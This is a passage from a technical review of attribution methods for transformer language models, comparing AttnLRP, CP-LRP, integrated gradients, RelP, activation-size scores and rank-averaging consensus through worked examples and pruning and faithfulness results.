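CP-LRP gives every query and key row a score of zero. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, these make up 163,840 of the 1,376,256 neuron rows, or 12%. Achtibat and colleagues extend CP-LRP to gated blocks by also holding the gate constant, which raises the share of zero-scoring rows to 45%. If a tester ranked rows by absolute relevance, the choice of the lowest 10% would depend entirely on how the software breaks ties.

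### Where AttnLRP gives up strict conservation

Under AttnLRP, half of the attention output's relevance goes to the weights and must then pass through the softmax. Write s_j for the scores before the softmax, a_j for the resulting weights and R_j for the relevance of each weight. The rule is

relevance of s_j = s_j · (R_j − a_j · Σ_k R_k)

Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has relevance 1.5 and the second has none, the first score receives 2 · (1.5 − 0.88 · 1.5) = 0.36 and the second receives 0. The remaining 1.14 is not assigned to either score.

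Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss. A softmax over N positions returns 1/N for each even when all scores are zero, so they treat part of its output as a built-in constant, like the bias of a linear layer. Earlier variants enforced conservation by spreading the missing relevance evenly over the scores or by applying the identity rule. Both methods can give relevance to a score that is exactly zero, and the epsilon rule then divides by that zero in the next step. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both on LLaMA 2-7B with a question about the 1922 Everest expedition, the relevances reached magnitudes of 10^15 and the heatmaps looked like random noise. The relevances from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP gave the most relevance to the correct token of the passage, while CP-LRP favoured the token that marks the start of the text.

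The softmax rule has two weaknesses that follow from its formula. If one weight is almost 1 and has all the relevance, the bracket is almost zero, so almost no relevance reaches the scores. AttnLRP therefore has the same problem as the gradient with heads that put nearly all their weight on one position, although the half of the relevance that goes to the values survives. The rule also depends on the size of the scores, while the softmax depends only on the differences between them. Adding 10 to both scores in the example leaves the weights unchanged, but the relevances become 2.15 and −1.79 instead of 0.36 and 0.

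### LRP as a modified gradient

Define ρ_j = R_j / z_j, the relevance of a unit per unit of its value. With ε close to zero, the epsilon rule becomes

R_i = x_i · Σ_j W_ji · ρ_j

The sum on the right is what ordinary backpropagation computes for a linear layer, with ρ in place of the gradient. So LRP is input times gradient, except that some operations use a different slope:

| Operation | Ordinary gradient | AttnLRP | CP-LRP |
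|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | W | W | W |
| Activation function σ(z) | slope at z | σ(z)/z | σ(z)/z |
| Normalisation x/g(x) | full derivative | 1/g(x) | 1/g(x) |
| Weight times value | v for the weight, a for the value | v/2 and a/2 | 0 and a |
| Softmax | full derivative | full derivative | not used |

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists the code changes that produce such slopes. For example, the program halves the slope of a product by replacing the product with half of itself plus half of a copy that the software treats as constant. The model's output stays the same, and a standard backward pass returns the coefficient ρ for every unit in the network. Each unit's relevance is its value times its ρ, so one pass scores all tokens and all neuron rows.

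In the example, the AttnLRP coefficients are (3, 0.25, 0.25, 0.05), exactly the average slopes that IG computes along its path from zero. For an activation function with σ(0) = 0, the average slope between 0 and z is σ(z)/z. For a product of two factors that both grow from zero, the average slope is half the final slope. For these two kinds of operation, AttnLRP in effect applies IG with a zero reference to each operation separately, using a formula for the average instead of 16 or more passes. This does not hold for normalisation or the softmax.

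Gradient and relevance methods are therefore closely related. Both multiply a value by a slope, but they differ in which slope they use and the range over which they average it. Averaging separately at each operation takes little compute, but the separate references may be inconsistent with each other. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a network computes min(x3, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x3). If x3 = 4, the ReLU returns 0, the constant 1 supplies the whole output, and the epsilon rule assigns all the relevance to that constant. Although the function is the same, x3 now scores 0 and ranks below x4, while IG still gives x3 a score of 1.

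### RelP

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the modified slopes to approximate *activation patching*, which runs a model on one prompt, replaces one component's activation with its activation from a second prompt, and records how the output changes. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. A common shortcut, attribution patching, multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient. RelP replaces the gradient with ρ and, like attribution patching, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

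The test used 100 pairs of prompts in which a model must name the person who receives an object, as in "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a book to A". The second prompt of each pair swaps the two names. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correlated each shortcut's scores with the results of activation patching. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear match. They scored the outputs of whole blocks at each position, rather than tokens or neuron rows.

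| Model | Feed-forward output: gradient → RelP | Attention output: gradient → RelP | Running sum: gradient → RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

RelP was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models, which is good evidence that the ordinary slope is a poor guide inside a deep network. The match was weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. The experiments changed only the slopes for normalisation, activation functions and gates. They support those rules, but they used no special rule for attention, so they do not settle the dispute between AttnLRP and CP-LRP.

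Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also found that RelP was about as faithful as 10-step IG in a subject-verb agreement test. But similar faithfulness does not mean that two methods select the same units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares RelP with an IG-based method and reports that they select different sets of units, spread differently across the layers.

### The 2024 tests of AttnLRP

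Achtibat and colleagues tested token rankings on then-current models. For LLaMA 2-7B, they replaced token embeddings with zeros, once starting from the highest-ranked token and once from the lowest, and measured the area between the two logit curves. They did this for classifying IMDB film reviews and for predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. For Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL, they checked how often the top-ranked token lay inside the marked answer to a question. This test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because a model may also need words outside the answer to find it.

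| Method | IMDB, area | Wikipedia, area | Mixtral, top token in answer | Flan-T5-XL, top token in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Input times gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| IG, 20 steps | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

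Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, which in this comparison were first weighted by their gradients. It came close to AttnLRP on Wikipedia and tied with it on Flan-T5-XL, but it cannot score neuron rows in feed-forward blocks.

The gap between AttnLRP and input times gradient is the most informative result in the table, since the two methods differ only in the slopes they use. The comparison with IG is harder to interpret because part of IG's deficit may be integration error. Twenty steps is the low end of what Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and a path that starts at zero needs more than twenty in a model with normalisation layers.

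Achtibat and colleagues also replaced CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's one group at a time. On LLaMA 2-7B, the new attention rules raised the IMDB area from 1.72 to 2.09, and equal splitting in the gated feed-forward blocks raised it further to 2.50. On Wikipedia, the area rose from 7.85 to 9.49 and then to 10.93. About half of AttnLRP's advantage therefore came from the change to the feed-forward blocks.

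They used the same backward pass to find internal units. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which the small model Phi-1.5 completed with "Arctic", a feed-forward neuron in layer 17 stood out. It responded most strongly to sentences about cold. When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified one that they had linked to sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the candy store. The example shows that relevance can help find neurons that affect the output. But they changed both neurons at once, and amplifying a neuron far beyond its usual range doesn't test its contribution to the original answer.

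### Rules for positions and for any operation

Many current models encode word order by rotating each query and key vector by an angle that depends on its position. AttnLRP passes relevance back through the rotation but assigns none to the position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) treats each position as an extra input at every layer. The rotation is a factor in a product, so it receives half the relevance of the rotated query or key. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance of its embedding and of its position in all layers.

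The gains on language models were mostly small. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3-8B, the area under the curve for the best tokens rose from 0.365 with AttnLRP to 0.377, and on next-token prediction from 0.559 to 0.562. On IMDB with LLaMA 2-7B, it rose from 0.779 to 0.796. The positional scores alone did about as well as AttnLRP, which Bakish and colleagues take as evidence that earlier variants missed an important signal.

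However, in the same paper, dropping the separate positional inputs for each layer lowered the IMDB figure to 0.759, below plain AttnLRP. The benefit therefore depends heavily on collecting positive relevance layer by layer, and collecting it from queries and keys in the same way might help without involving position. Discarding negative relevance also means the scores no longer add up to the output or show which tokens counted against it.

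*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) addresses a practical objection to LRP, that someone must write rules for every new architecture. Its method, DynamicLRP, assigns rules to 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of to whole layers. Deep learning software already records a graph of these operations to compute gradients, but it stores only the values needed for this. An addition has slope 1 with respect to each input, so the software does not keep the inputs' values, which LRP needs to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, and continues through the graph until it finds a stored value from which it can recompute the missing inputs. The total computation grows at the same rate as that of an ordinary backward pass.

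The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including every operation in Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-270M and Qwen3-0.6B. Lee and Millan Arias did not test faithfulness on these three models. Their text tests used RoBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large, and the top-ranked token lay inside the model's own answer for 97.5% and 98.6% of questions, respectively.

Layer-wise relevance propagation covers many operations, but which rule is right for each remains unsettled. For a sum a + b, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the inputs' absolute values. If the inputs are 5 and −4 and the relevance is 1, they receive 0.56 and 0.44, while the epsilon rule would give them 5 and −4. Both divisions conserve relevance. Every block of a transformer adds its output to the running sum, so this choice alone could reorder a ranking.

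### Where LRP diverges from leave-one-out

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed criticism of these rules in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. They compare LRP with leave-one-out, which measures how much the output falls when inputs are removed one at a time. The two agree exactly for a purely linear function, and they attribute the disagreement in transformers to two of AttnLRP's rules.

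AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so the scores for a longer product depend on the order of multiplication. Take f = x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If a network computes (x1·x2)·x3, the first split gives 12 to x3 and 12 to the pair, and the second gives 6 each to x1 and x2, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it computes x1·(x2·x3), they are (12, 6, 6). Leave-one-out gives (24, 24, 24) in both cases, and IG with a zero reference gives (8, 8, 8). AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance, as earlier LRP rules did in the ReLU networks of Sundararajan and colleagues. AttnLRP and IG with a zero reference agree on a product of two factors but not, in general, on longer products.

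You and colleagues tested how much this matters in trained networks by building two small attention models without a softmax and training them to recognise handwritten digits. The models had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the query, key and value matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's pixel scores for the two models correlated at only 0.79. Their correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one model and −0.07 for the other. IG is implementation-invariant, so it gave both models identical scores, but those scores still disagreed with leave-one-out, with a correlation of −0.37.

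The second rule they blame is the one for the softmax, for two reasons. Equal scores produce equal weights by default, so relevance spread over those weights reflects no evidence from the input. And when scores are large but similar, the local slope is a poor guide to what would happen if an input were removed. You et al. tested this on BERT-base, a 12-layer model from 2018, with film review sentences from SST and full reviews from IMDB. They used CP-LRP for comparison because it skips the softmax.

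| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: area between curves | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: area between curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| IG | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

They also switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in only some layers. On SST, switching the last six layers raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly higher than switching all twelve, while switching the first six raised it only to 0.29. You and colleagues conclude that the softmax rule is most harmful in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well. Switching the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and switching the first seven to nine gave the highest value, 0.30.

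### What a defender can answer

The proof about products is correct, and no choice of ε removes the problem it shows. How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. If a user wants to know which words a function depends on, the order of multiplication should make no difference. But a neuron row exists only in a particular implementation, and someone pruning a model wants to know about the rows that model has. IG scores for internal units also change if a different set of units computes the same function. Implementation dependence is therefore a more serious fault in token rankings than in row rankings, although a row score that changes with the placement of brackets is still partly arbitrary.

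The evidence against the softmax rule is weaker. CP-LRP differs from AttnLRP in two ways, since it also gives the values all of the relevance instead of half. You et al. acknowledge that the gap between the variants reflects both changes, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the softmax rule. Their argument about equal scores also doesn't match the formula, because when all scores are zero, the rule multiplies by zero and passes nothing back through the softmax. The large gain also appeared only on SST, and BERT processes text in both directions, unlike the models that generate text today.

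A defender of LRP can also question whether leave-one-out is a good standard. Leave-one-out counts the product x1·x2 twice, and when two sentences each suffice for a prediction, it gives almost no credit to either. In the table above, its ranking separated the curves less well than AttnLRP's on both datasets. The difference is small on SST. It is large on IMDB, but leave-one-out was at a disadvantage there because it had scored single tokens, while the test removed blocks of 16. A method at least doesn't need to agree closely with single-token removals to do well when many tokens are removed.

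The better variant on SST also depended on the order in which tokens were removed. AttnLRP was better at finding the tokens that mattered most to the model's output. Removing those first gave an average output of 0.05, compared with 0.22 for CP-LRP. When the least relevant tokens were removed first, CP-LRP did better because it preserved more of the output, with an average of 1.00 compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP.

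## The case for scoring by activation size

IG and LRP both start from a chosen output and trace it back to the units that produced it. Activation scores leave the output aside and measure only how strongly each unit responds. Write h_i(x, t) for the output of neuron row i on sample text x at position t. The mean-activation score is then

score of row i = average of |h_i(x, t)| over all x and t

Averaging over texts ranks units. To rank the tokens of one prompt, we average over units instead:

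score of token t = average of |h_i(x, t)| over all units i in a layer

Both scores use the same numbers, but evidence that one works does not carry over to the other.

In the running example, f = x1·x2 + min(x3, 1) + 0.05·x4 at (0.5, 6, 4, 10), the order from largest to smallest is x4, x2, x3, x1. But zeroing x4 reduces the output the least, while zeroing x1 reduces it by two thirds.

### Why people who prune models use it

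The case for mean activation is that it measures the local effect of removing a row. Zeroing a row changes its output from h_i to 0, so the score equals the average change at that point in the network. If the removed rows always produced small outputs, the next operation receives almost the same input as before.

Wanda applies this reasoning to single weights. Setting the weight W_ij to zero changes the row's output by W_ij·x_j, so Wanda scores the weight by its absolute value times the typical size of input x_j. Eswar and colleagues use the root mean square (RMS) as the typical size. Apart from the bias, their row version can never be smaller than mean activation:

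average |h_i| ≤ Σ_j |W_ij| · average |x_j| ≤ Σ_j |W_ij| · RMS(x_j)

Mean activation and the Wanda score differ most when contributions cancel. A row with weights 3 and −3 on two inputs that always equal 1 has an output of 0 and a mean activation of 0, but a Wanda score of 6. In practice the two scores rank rows similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.88 on LLaMA-3.1-8B.

Both scores need only forward passes, so the software can discard each layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them. This means the scores need much less memory than IG. The averages also stabilize quickly, since eight samples of 128 tokens already supply 1,024 values per row.

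Mean activation also doesn't require the user to choose an output to explain. This is convenient for general pruning, but the score cannot separate evidence for one answer from evidence for another. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, tested for this problem by ranking the tokens of a text once for the predicted class and once for a different class. When they used attention weights alone, which also involve no target, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.999 or 1.00 on all five datasets with Llama-2. Mean activation would give a correlation of exactly 1 because its ranking doesn't depend on the class.

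The same limitation showed up when Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal makes a chat model refuse harmful requests. On LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing rows chosen with IG or LRP raised the refusal rate for hateful requests from 0.49 to at least 0.82, while removing rows chosen by activation size lowered it to 0.12.

### Why size and influence come apart

Input times gradient multiplies a unit's value by its slope, and mean activation uses only the value. In the example, x4 is large but has a slope of 0.05, while x1 is small but has a slope of 6 because it is multiplied by x2.

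The size of an activation is also partly arbitrary. If we multiply one row of the "up" matrix in a gated feed-forward block by 10 and divide the matching column of the "down" matrix by 10, the model computes the same function, but the row's mean activation and Wanda score become ten times as large. Its gradient becomes a tenth as large, so activation times gradient does not change. Scale matters a lot when a ranking pools all the rows of a model, as the audit's does, because the rows come from matrices whose outputs may have quite different scales.

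In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how a small value in one channel can produce very large outputs. They gave LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens and examined the feed-forward block in its second layer. For the first token of one sequence, a single channel (one entry of the block's input vector) had a value of 8.8, while all other entries were below 2 in absolute value. The block's outputs can reach about 400 because the channel feeds both the gate factor and the up factor, so the output grows roughly with the square of the channel's value. Almost all of the effect passes through one neuron.

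Mao and colleagues then fed the block random numbers. The huge outputs appeared when they put the largest number in that channel, but not when they put it in either of two other channels.

A ranking by size would put the output of 400 far above the channel's 8.8 that triggered it. Averaging over text makes the trigger even harder to see. The channel's absolute value averaged 0.74 on the other four tokens. If the remaining tokens of a 128-token text were similar, including the first token would raise the channel's average only to 0.80.

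### Large activations at first tokens and punctuation

Researchers call these outliers *massive activations*. They are a particular problem for token rankings because they occur at predictable positions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested every vocabulary entry as the first token in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the entries produced massive activations. This happens because the first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. Full stops and newlines behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

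These tokens also tend to be attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists the first token, newlines, full stops, commas and function words such as "the" and "of" among the sinks.

A rough calculation shows how this affects a ranking. Suppose that a model has 2,048 channels with an average absolute value of 0.5, and that the first token has one additional outlier of 400. The first token's mean absolute activation rises from 0.5 to about 0.7, while its L2 norm rises from about 23 to about 400. It ranks first under both rules, but under the norm it leads by a factor of nearly 18. Someone using either ranking to find out why a model called a review positive would see the first word at the top because of its position, whatever the word was.

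The high score does not reflect which word the token is. The outlier entries dominate the vector's size, so normalisation shrinks the other entries almost to nothing. Sun and colleagues found that the normalised vectors of different outlier tokens point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities approaching 1.

The choice of layer also matters. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the outliers emerge abruptly within a single layer. In Qwen3-8B, Sun and colleagues traced them to block 14 of 72, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Blocks 70 and 72 cancel the outliers by adding large values of the opposite sign. A token ranking from the middle of this model can therefore look quite different from one taken at either end.

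Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch to see whether the size of the outliers matters for performance. The standard design had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. With extra normalisation, including on the queries and keys, the largest activation fell to 92 and the perplexity to 10.0. Without weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, the largest activation was 12,275 and the perplexity 10.4. So a model can predict text equally well with outliers about forty times smaller. Zeroing the outliers in a finished model could still harm its performance, because the model may have learned to rely on them.

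### Combining activations with other signals

The better activation methods add information about what the rest of the network does with an activation. Contrast-CAT, the method of Han and colleagues, does this for text classifiers. For class c, it scores token i as

score of token i = Σ_l a_i^l · Σ_j (∂f_c/∂A_ij^l) · (A_ij^l − R_ij^l)

Here A_ij^l is the token's activation in channel j of layer l, and a_i^l is the average attention the token receives in that layer. R is the activation from a reference text that the model assigns to class c with probability below 0.001. Subtracting R removes whatever the two texts share. Han and colleagues designed the method to remove features irrelevant to the class, but it should also remove much of the outlier pattern at the first token.

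BERT classified "It is very slow" as negative. Contrast-CAT, whose references included "It is a whole lot of fun", gave "slow" the highest score. AttCAT, an earlier method that uses activations, gradients and attention without a reference, failed to pick out "slow".

The full method computes one set of scores for each of 30 references. It then removes the top-scoring tokens of each set one by one, measures how far the class probability falls, and keeps only the sets whose average fall is at least one standard deviation above the mean. It averages these sets to get the final scores.

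Han and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2 7B with five classification datasets, removing 10% to 90% of the tokens. The table gives the area under the curve of the drop in class probability as tokens are removed. The first number in each cell is for removing the most relevant tokens first (higher is better), and the second is for removing the least relevant first (lower is better).

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST2 | IMDB | AG News |
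|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.174 / 0.217 | 0.095 / 0.177 | 0.244 / 0.334 | 0.132 / 0.203 | 0.163 / 0.167 |
| AttCAT | 0.354 / 0.233 | 0.339 / 0.463 | 0.395 / 0.313 | 0.368 / 0.150 | 0.282 / 0.183 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.554 / 0.233 | 0.727 / 0.170 | 0.622 / 0.218 | 0.620 / 0.146 | 0.473 / 0.136 |

Contrast-CAT is far ahead when the test deletes the top-ranked tokens first. Its lead is much smaller when the bottom-ranked tokens are deleted first, and on Amazon reviews plain attention weights do better. One likely reason is that Contrast-CAT selects its scores with a most-relevant-first deletion test, and the evaluation uses nearly the same test. On BERT, adding this selection step raised the average area from 0.556 to 0.696. That increase is more than half of the total gain over a version with no attention weights, no selection and a single reference. The selection step gives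 Contrast-CAT an advantage over methods that are not allowed to run deletion tests on the prompt they are explaining. The Llama-2 comparison also leaves out IG and AttnLRP.

The choice of references also matters. On Amazon reviews with BERT, the area was 0.703 with references from other classes, 0.513 with random ones and 0.144 with references from the same class. This is the same problem as choosing a reference input for IG, because without the attention weights, the formula is one-step IG applied to each layer's activations, starting from R. Its success is evidence for combining activations with gradients and a suitable reference, but gives little support to scoring by activation size alone.

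Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, compared scoring features by activation size with scoring them by activation times gradient. They used a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses activations as a few active features at a time) to extract the features from the last layer of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They deleted features in order of score, and in a separate test added them back to an empty representation. In the deletion tests, where a lower area under the curve is better, ranking by size scored between 19 and 22, compared with about 25 for a random order. In the insertion test, where higher is better, size also scored between 19 and 22, and the random order scored 10. Activation times gradient did better than size in both kinds of test.

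Activation size is therefore informative in this setting, and Dreyer and colleagues suggest using it in place of relevance when there is no particular output to explain. But last-layer features are a favourable case, because little of the network remains to amplify or block them. For text generation, *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) weights activations by gradients because neurons that encode specialist knowledge can be strongly active while the model is producing a common word.

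### Stable rankings that are wrong

If a ranking hardly changes with the sample text, it is tempting to trust it. Eswar and colleagues checked whether this is justified. They computed each score on 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 text samples, each set containing the smaller ones, and compared the resulting rankings of neuron rows. They also recomputed the scores on 128 samples from C4. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose perplexity is 10.6 with all its rows in place:

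| | Wanda, row version | Mean activation | IG | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, 8 vs 128 samples | 0.9998 | 0.994 | 0.965 | 0.913 |
| Jaccard overlap of lowest 30%, 8 vs 128 samples | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity without lowest 30% | 360,083 | 139,874 | 98 | 830 |
| Rank correlation, WikiText vs C4 | 0.9998 | 0.993 | 0.970 | 0.923 |
| Jaccard overlap of lowest 30%, WikiText vs C4 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
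| Perplexity without lowest 30%, C4 scores | 334,291 | 264,304 | 206 | 732 |

The two most stable rankings are by far the worst at identifying which rows the model can do without. Removing the lowest 30% by mean activation raises the model's perplexity above 128,256, the number of tokens in its vocabulary, so it predicts text worse than if it guessed evenly. On Qwen3-8B, mean activation also gives a more stable ranking than IG (a correlation of 0.995, against 0.982) but a much higher perplexity (65,913, against 229). Mean activation does not fail at every fraction on every model, since removing the lowest 5% or 10% left Gemma-3-12B unharmed.

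More sample text does not solve the problem. With only eight samples, IG gave a perplexity of 123 on LLaMA-3.1-8B and LRP gave 1,092. Mean activation never got below about 86,000 with any number of samples, and Wanda's perplexity rose from about 197,000 with eight samples to 360,000 with 128. But small differences between such badly damaged models mean little. Between 64 and 128 samples, the perplexity for mean activation rose from 86,000 to 140,000, although the two sets of removed rows were nearly identical, with an overlap of 0.98.

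The C4 results show that mean activation's stability does not make it a better choice than IG when the scoring text and the test text differ. When the scores came from C4 and the test text from WikiText, IG's perplexity doubled and mean activation's nearly doubled, but IG's was still more than a thousand times lower.

A score can settle to a stable average and still measure the wrong quantity. The magnitude rule in the same audit uses only the weights, so its ranking is identical for every sample, yet removing its lowest-ranked 30% gives a perplexity of about 1,050,000. Mean activation is stable for a similar reason, because the typical size of a row's output depends largely on its weights. IG and LRP scores also depend on how the next-token loss responds to each row, which varies more from text to text. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the mean-activation ranking correlates negatively with both the IG ranking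 (−0.44) and the LRP ranking (−0.36).

The errors are most visible at the bottom of the ranking. Removing the bottom 5% of rows gave a perplexity of 4,175 for mean activation and 13.3 for IG. This shows that many small activations matter, as one would expect if some of those rows act like x1 in the example. Removing the top 5% by mean activation gave a perplexity of about 715,000, similar to IG's 653,000 and LRP's 611,000, while removing a random 5% in the same test gave 101. The top 5% result does not show that every large activation matters, because a set of nearly 69,000 rows needs to include only some essential ones to break the model.

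An unstable ranking can still be useful. LRP's lowest 30% of rows at 8 samples and at 128 samples had an overlap of only 0.63, but the perplexity after removal changed only from 1,092 to 830. Many rows seem to be about equally expendable, so a method can select different ones each time and do similar damage.

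## The case for combining rankings

IG and LRP are both far better than activation size at finding rows that can be removed with little harm to the model, but many of the rows they select are different. Their errors also have different causes. IG with 16 steps can miss much of what happens near a zero reference, while LRP scores depend on the order in which a network multiplies its factors. Averaging the two rankings might cancel some of these errors, and it adds only one backward pass to the 16 that IG already needs.

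### Averaging ranks

The method, called a Borda count, comes from voting. Every voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets more points the higher it stands in each ranking. When every voter ranks every candidate, total points and average rank give the same order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the name to Jean-Charles de Borda, who worked in the 18th century, and notes that the rule favours compromise choices over ones that a narrower majority supports strongly.

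In Consensus-2, the voters are LRP and IG, and the candidates are the N neuron rows of a model. Let rank_M(i) be the position of row i in method M's ranking, counted from the bottom, so that rank 1 is the least important row and rank N the most important. Then

Consensus-2 score of row i = ½ · (rank_LRP(i)/N + rank_IG(i)/N)

Least-relevant-first removal starts with the lowest scores. In their appendix, Eswar and colleagues give the opposite convention for ranks, where a lower rank means higher importance, but they also say that rows with the lowest combined ranks are removed first. Following both statements would remove the most important rows first, which does not fit their results.

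The running example, f = x1·x2 + min(x3, 1) + 0.05·x4 at (0.5, 6, 4, 10), shows the effect of averaging rankings when two methods disagree. Tied inputs are each assigned the average of their positions.

| Input | IG score | IG rank | CP-LRP score | CP-LRP rank | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| x2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 |
| x3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
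| x4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

The combined order, from most to least important, is x2, x3, x1, x4. In it, x3, the compromise choice, moves ahead of x1, although zeroing x1 lowers the output by 3 and zeroing x3 lowers it by only 1. The averaged order is better than CP-LRP's, which puts x1 last, but worse than IG's, which is correct.

Averaging raw scores would require putting them on a common scale, which *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) does by transforming every method's scores to the same distribution. Signed scores can also cancel. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) gives the example of three methods that score a feature v, v and −2v. The mean is zero, although every method gives the feature a nonzero score. The paper therefore merges IG, LRP and a third method, DeepLIFT, according to how they rank the features by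 absolute value. But ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so moving up one place counts the same whether two features have nearly equal scores or very different ones.

### What averaging guarantees

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, gave the basic argument for averaging. Suppose that a feature has a true score t, and that two methods estimate it as a and b. Then

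½ · [(a − t)² + (b − t)²] = ((a + b)/2 − t)² + ((a − b)/2)²

The average squared error of the two methods equals the squared error of their average plus a term for how far apart they are. That term cannot be negative, so the squared error of their average is never larger than the average squared error of the two methods.

Averaging two methods' scores can greatly reduce error when their errors have opposite signs. If the true score is 10 and the methods give 7 and 15, their squared errors are 9 and 25, but their average, 11, has a squared error of only 1. If they give 13 and 15, the squared errors are again 9 and 25, but the average, 14, has a squared error of 16, which is worse than using the better method alone. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result for a broad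 class of quality measures based on squared error, in which the gain depends on how much the methods differ.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, derive a similar bound and conclude that aggregating does better than a single explanation method. The bound doesn't support that conclusion for someone who already has the better method. If both methods have independent errors that average zero, their mean beats the better method only when the standard deviation of the worse method's errors is less than √3 (about 1.7) times that of the better one's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit drops to 1.3.

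A removal test also measures the damage from zeroing a whole set of rows at once. No theorem guarantees that a consensus set does less damage than the sets it combines. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, removing the lowest 10% by Consensus-2 gave a perplexity of 257, compared with 34 for LRP and 26 for IG.

### Earlier experiments

Results on image classifiers are mixed. Rieger and Hansen averaged five methods and compared the average with each method on five networks by removing the most relevant image segments first. The average matched the best individual method on one network and beat it on the other four by up to 3.3 points, with scores ranging from about 67 to 87. A variant that marks down features on which the methods disagree added at most half a point. Decker and colleagues averaged seven methods on five networks, and the plain average had an error 0.2% to 17% higher than the best individual method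 on all five. Their optimised weights beat every individual method, but the procedure uses 50 trial perturbations to choose new weights for each prediction, which gives it the same kind of advantage that Contrast-CAT gets from its deletion tests.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried combining scores to rank edges, the connections between a model's components. They measured how well GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5-0.5B performed a task with only the top-ranked edges, varying the number of edges kept. Higher performance indicates a better ranking.

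| Scores | Average over three model-task pairs |
|---|---|
| Best single gradient-based method, a form of IG | 1.59 |
| Mean of three gradient-based methods, two of them forms of IG | 1.59 |
| Edge pruning, started from IG scores | 1.75 |
| Mean of all four | 1.83 |

Averaging three closely related methods gave no overall gain. It helped both models on a task that involves naming a person, but lowered Qwen-2.5-0.5B's multiple-choice result from 1.15 to 0.79. Adding edge pruning, which learns through training which edges to keep, did help. This fits the theory that different kinds of methods are worth combining, although edge pruning was also the strongest single method. Mondorf and colleagues found that taking the mean score for each edge worked better than taking the lowest, which roughly keeps the edges that all methods select, or the highest, which keeps those that any method selects.

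### Consensus-2 at 30% removal

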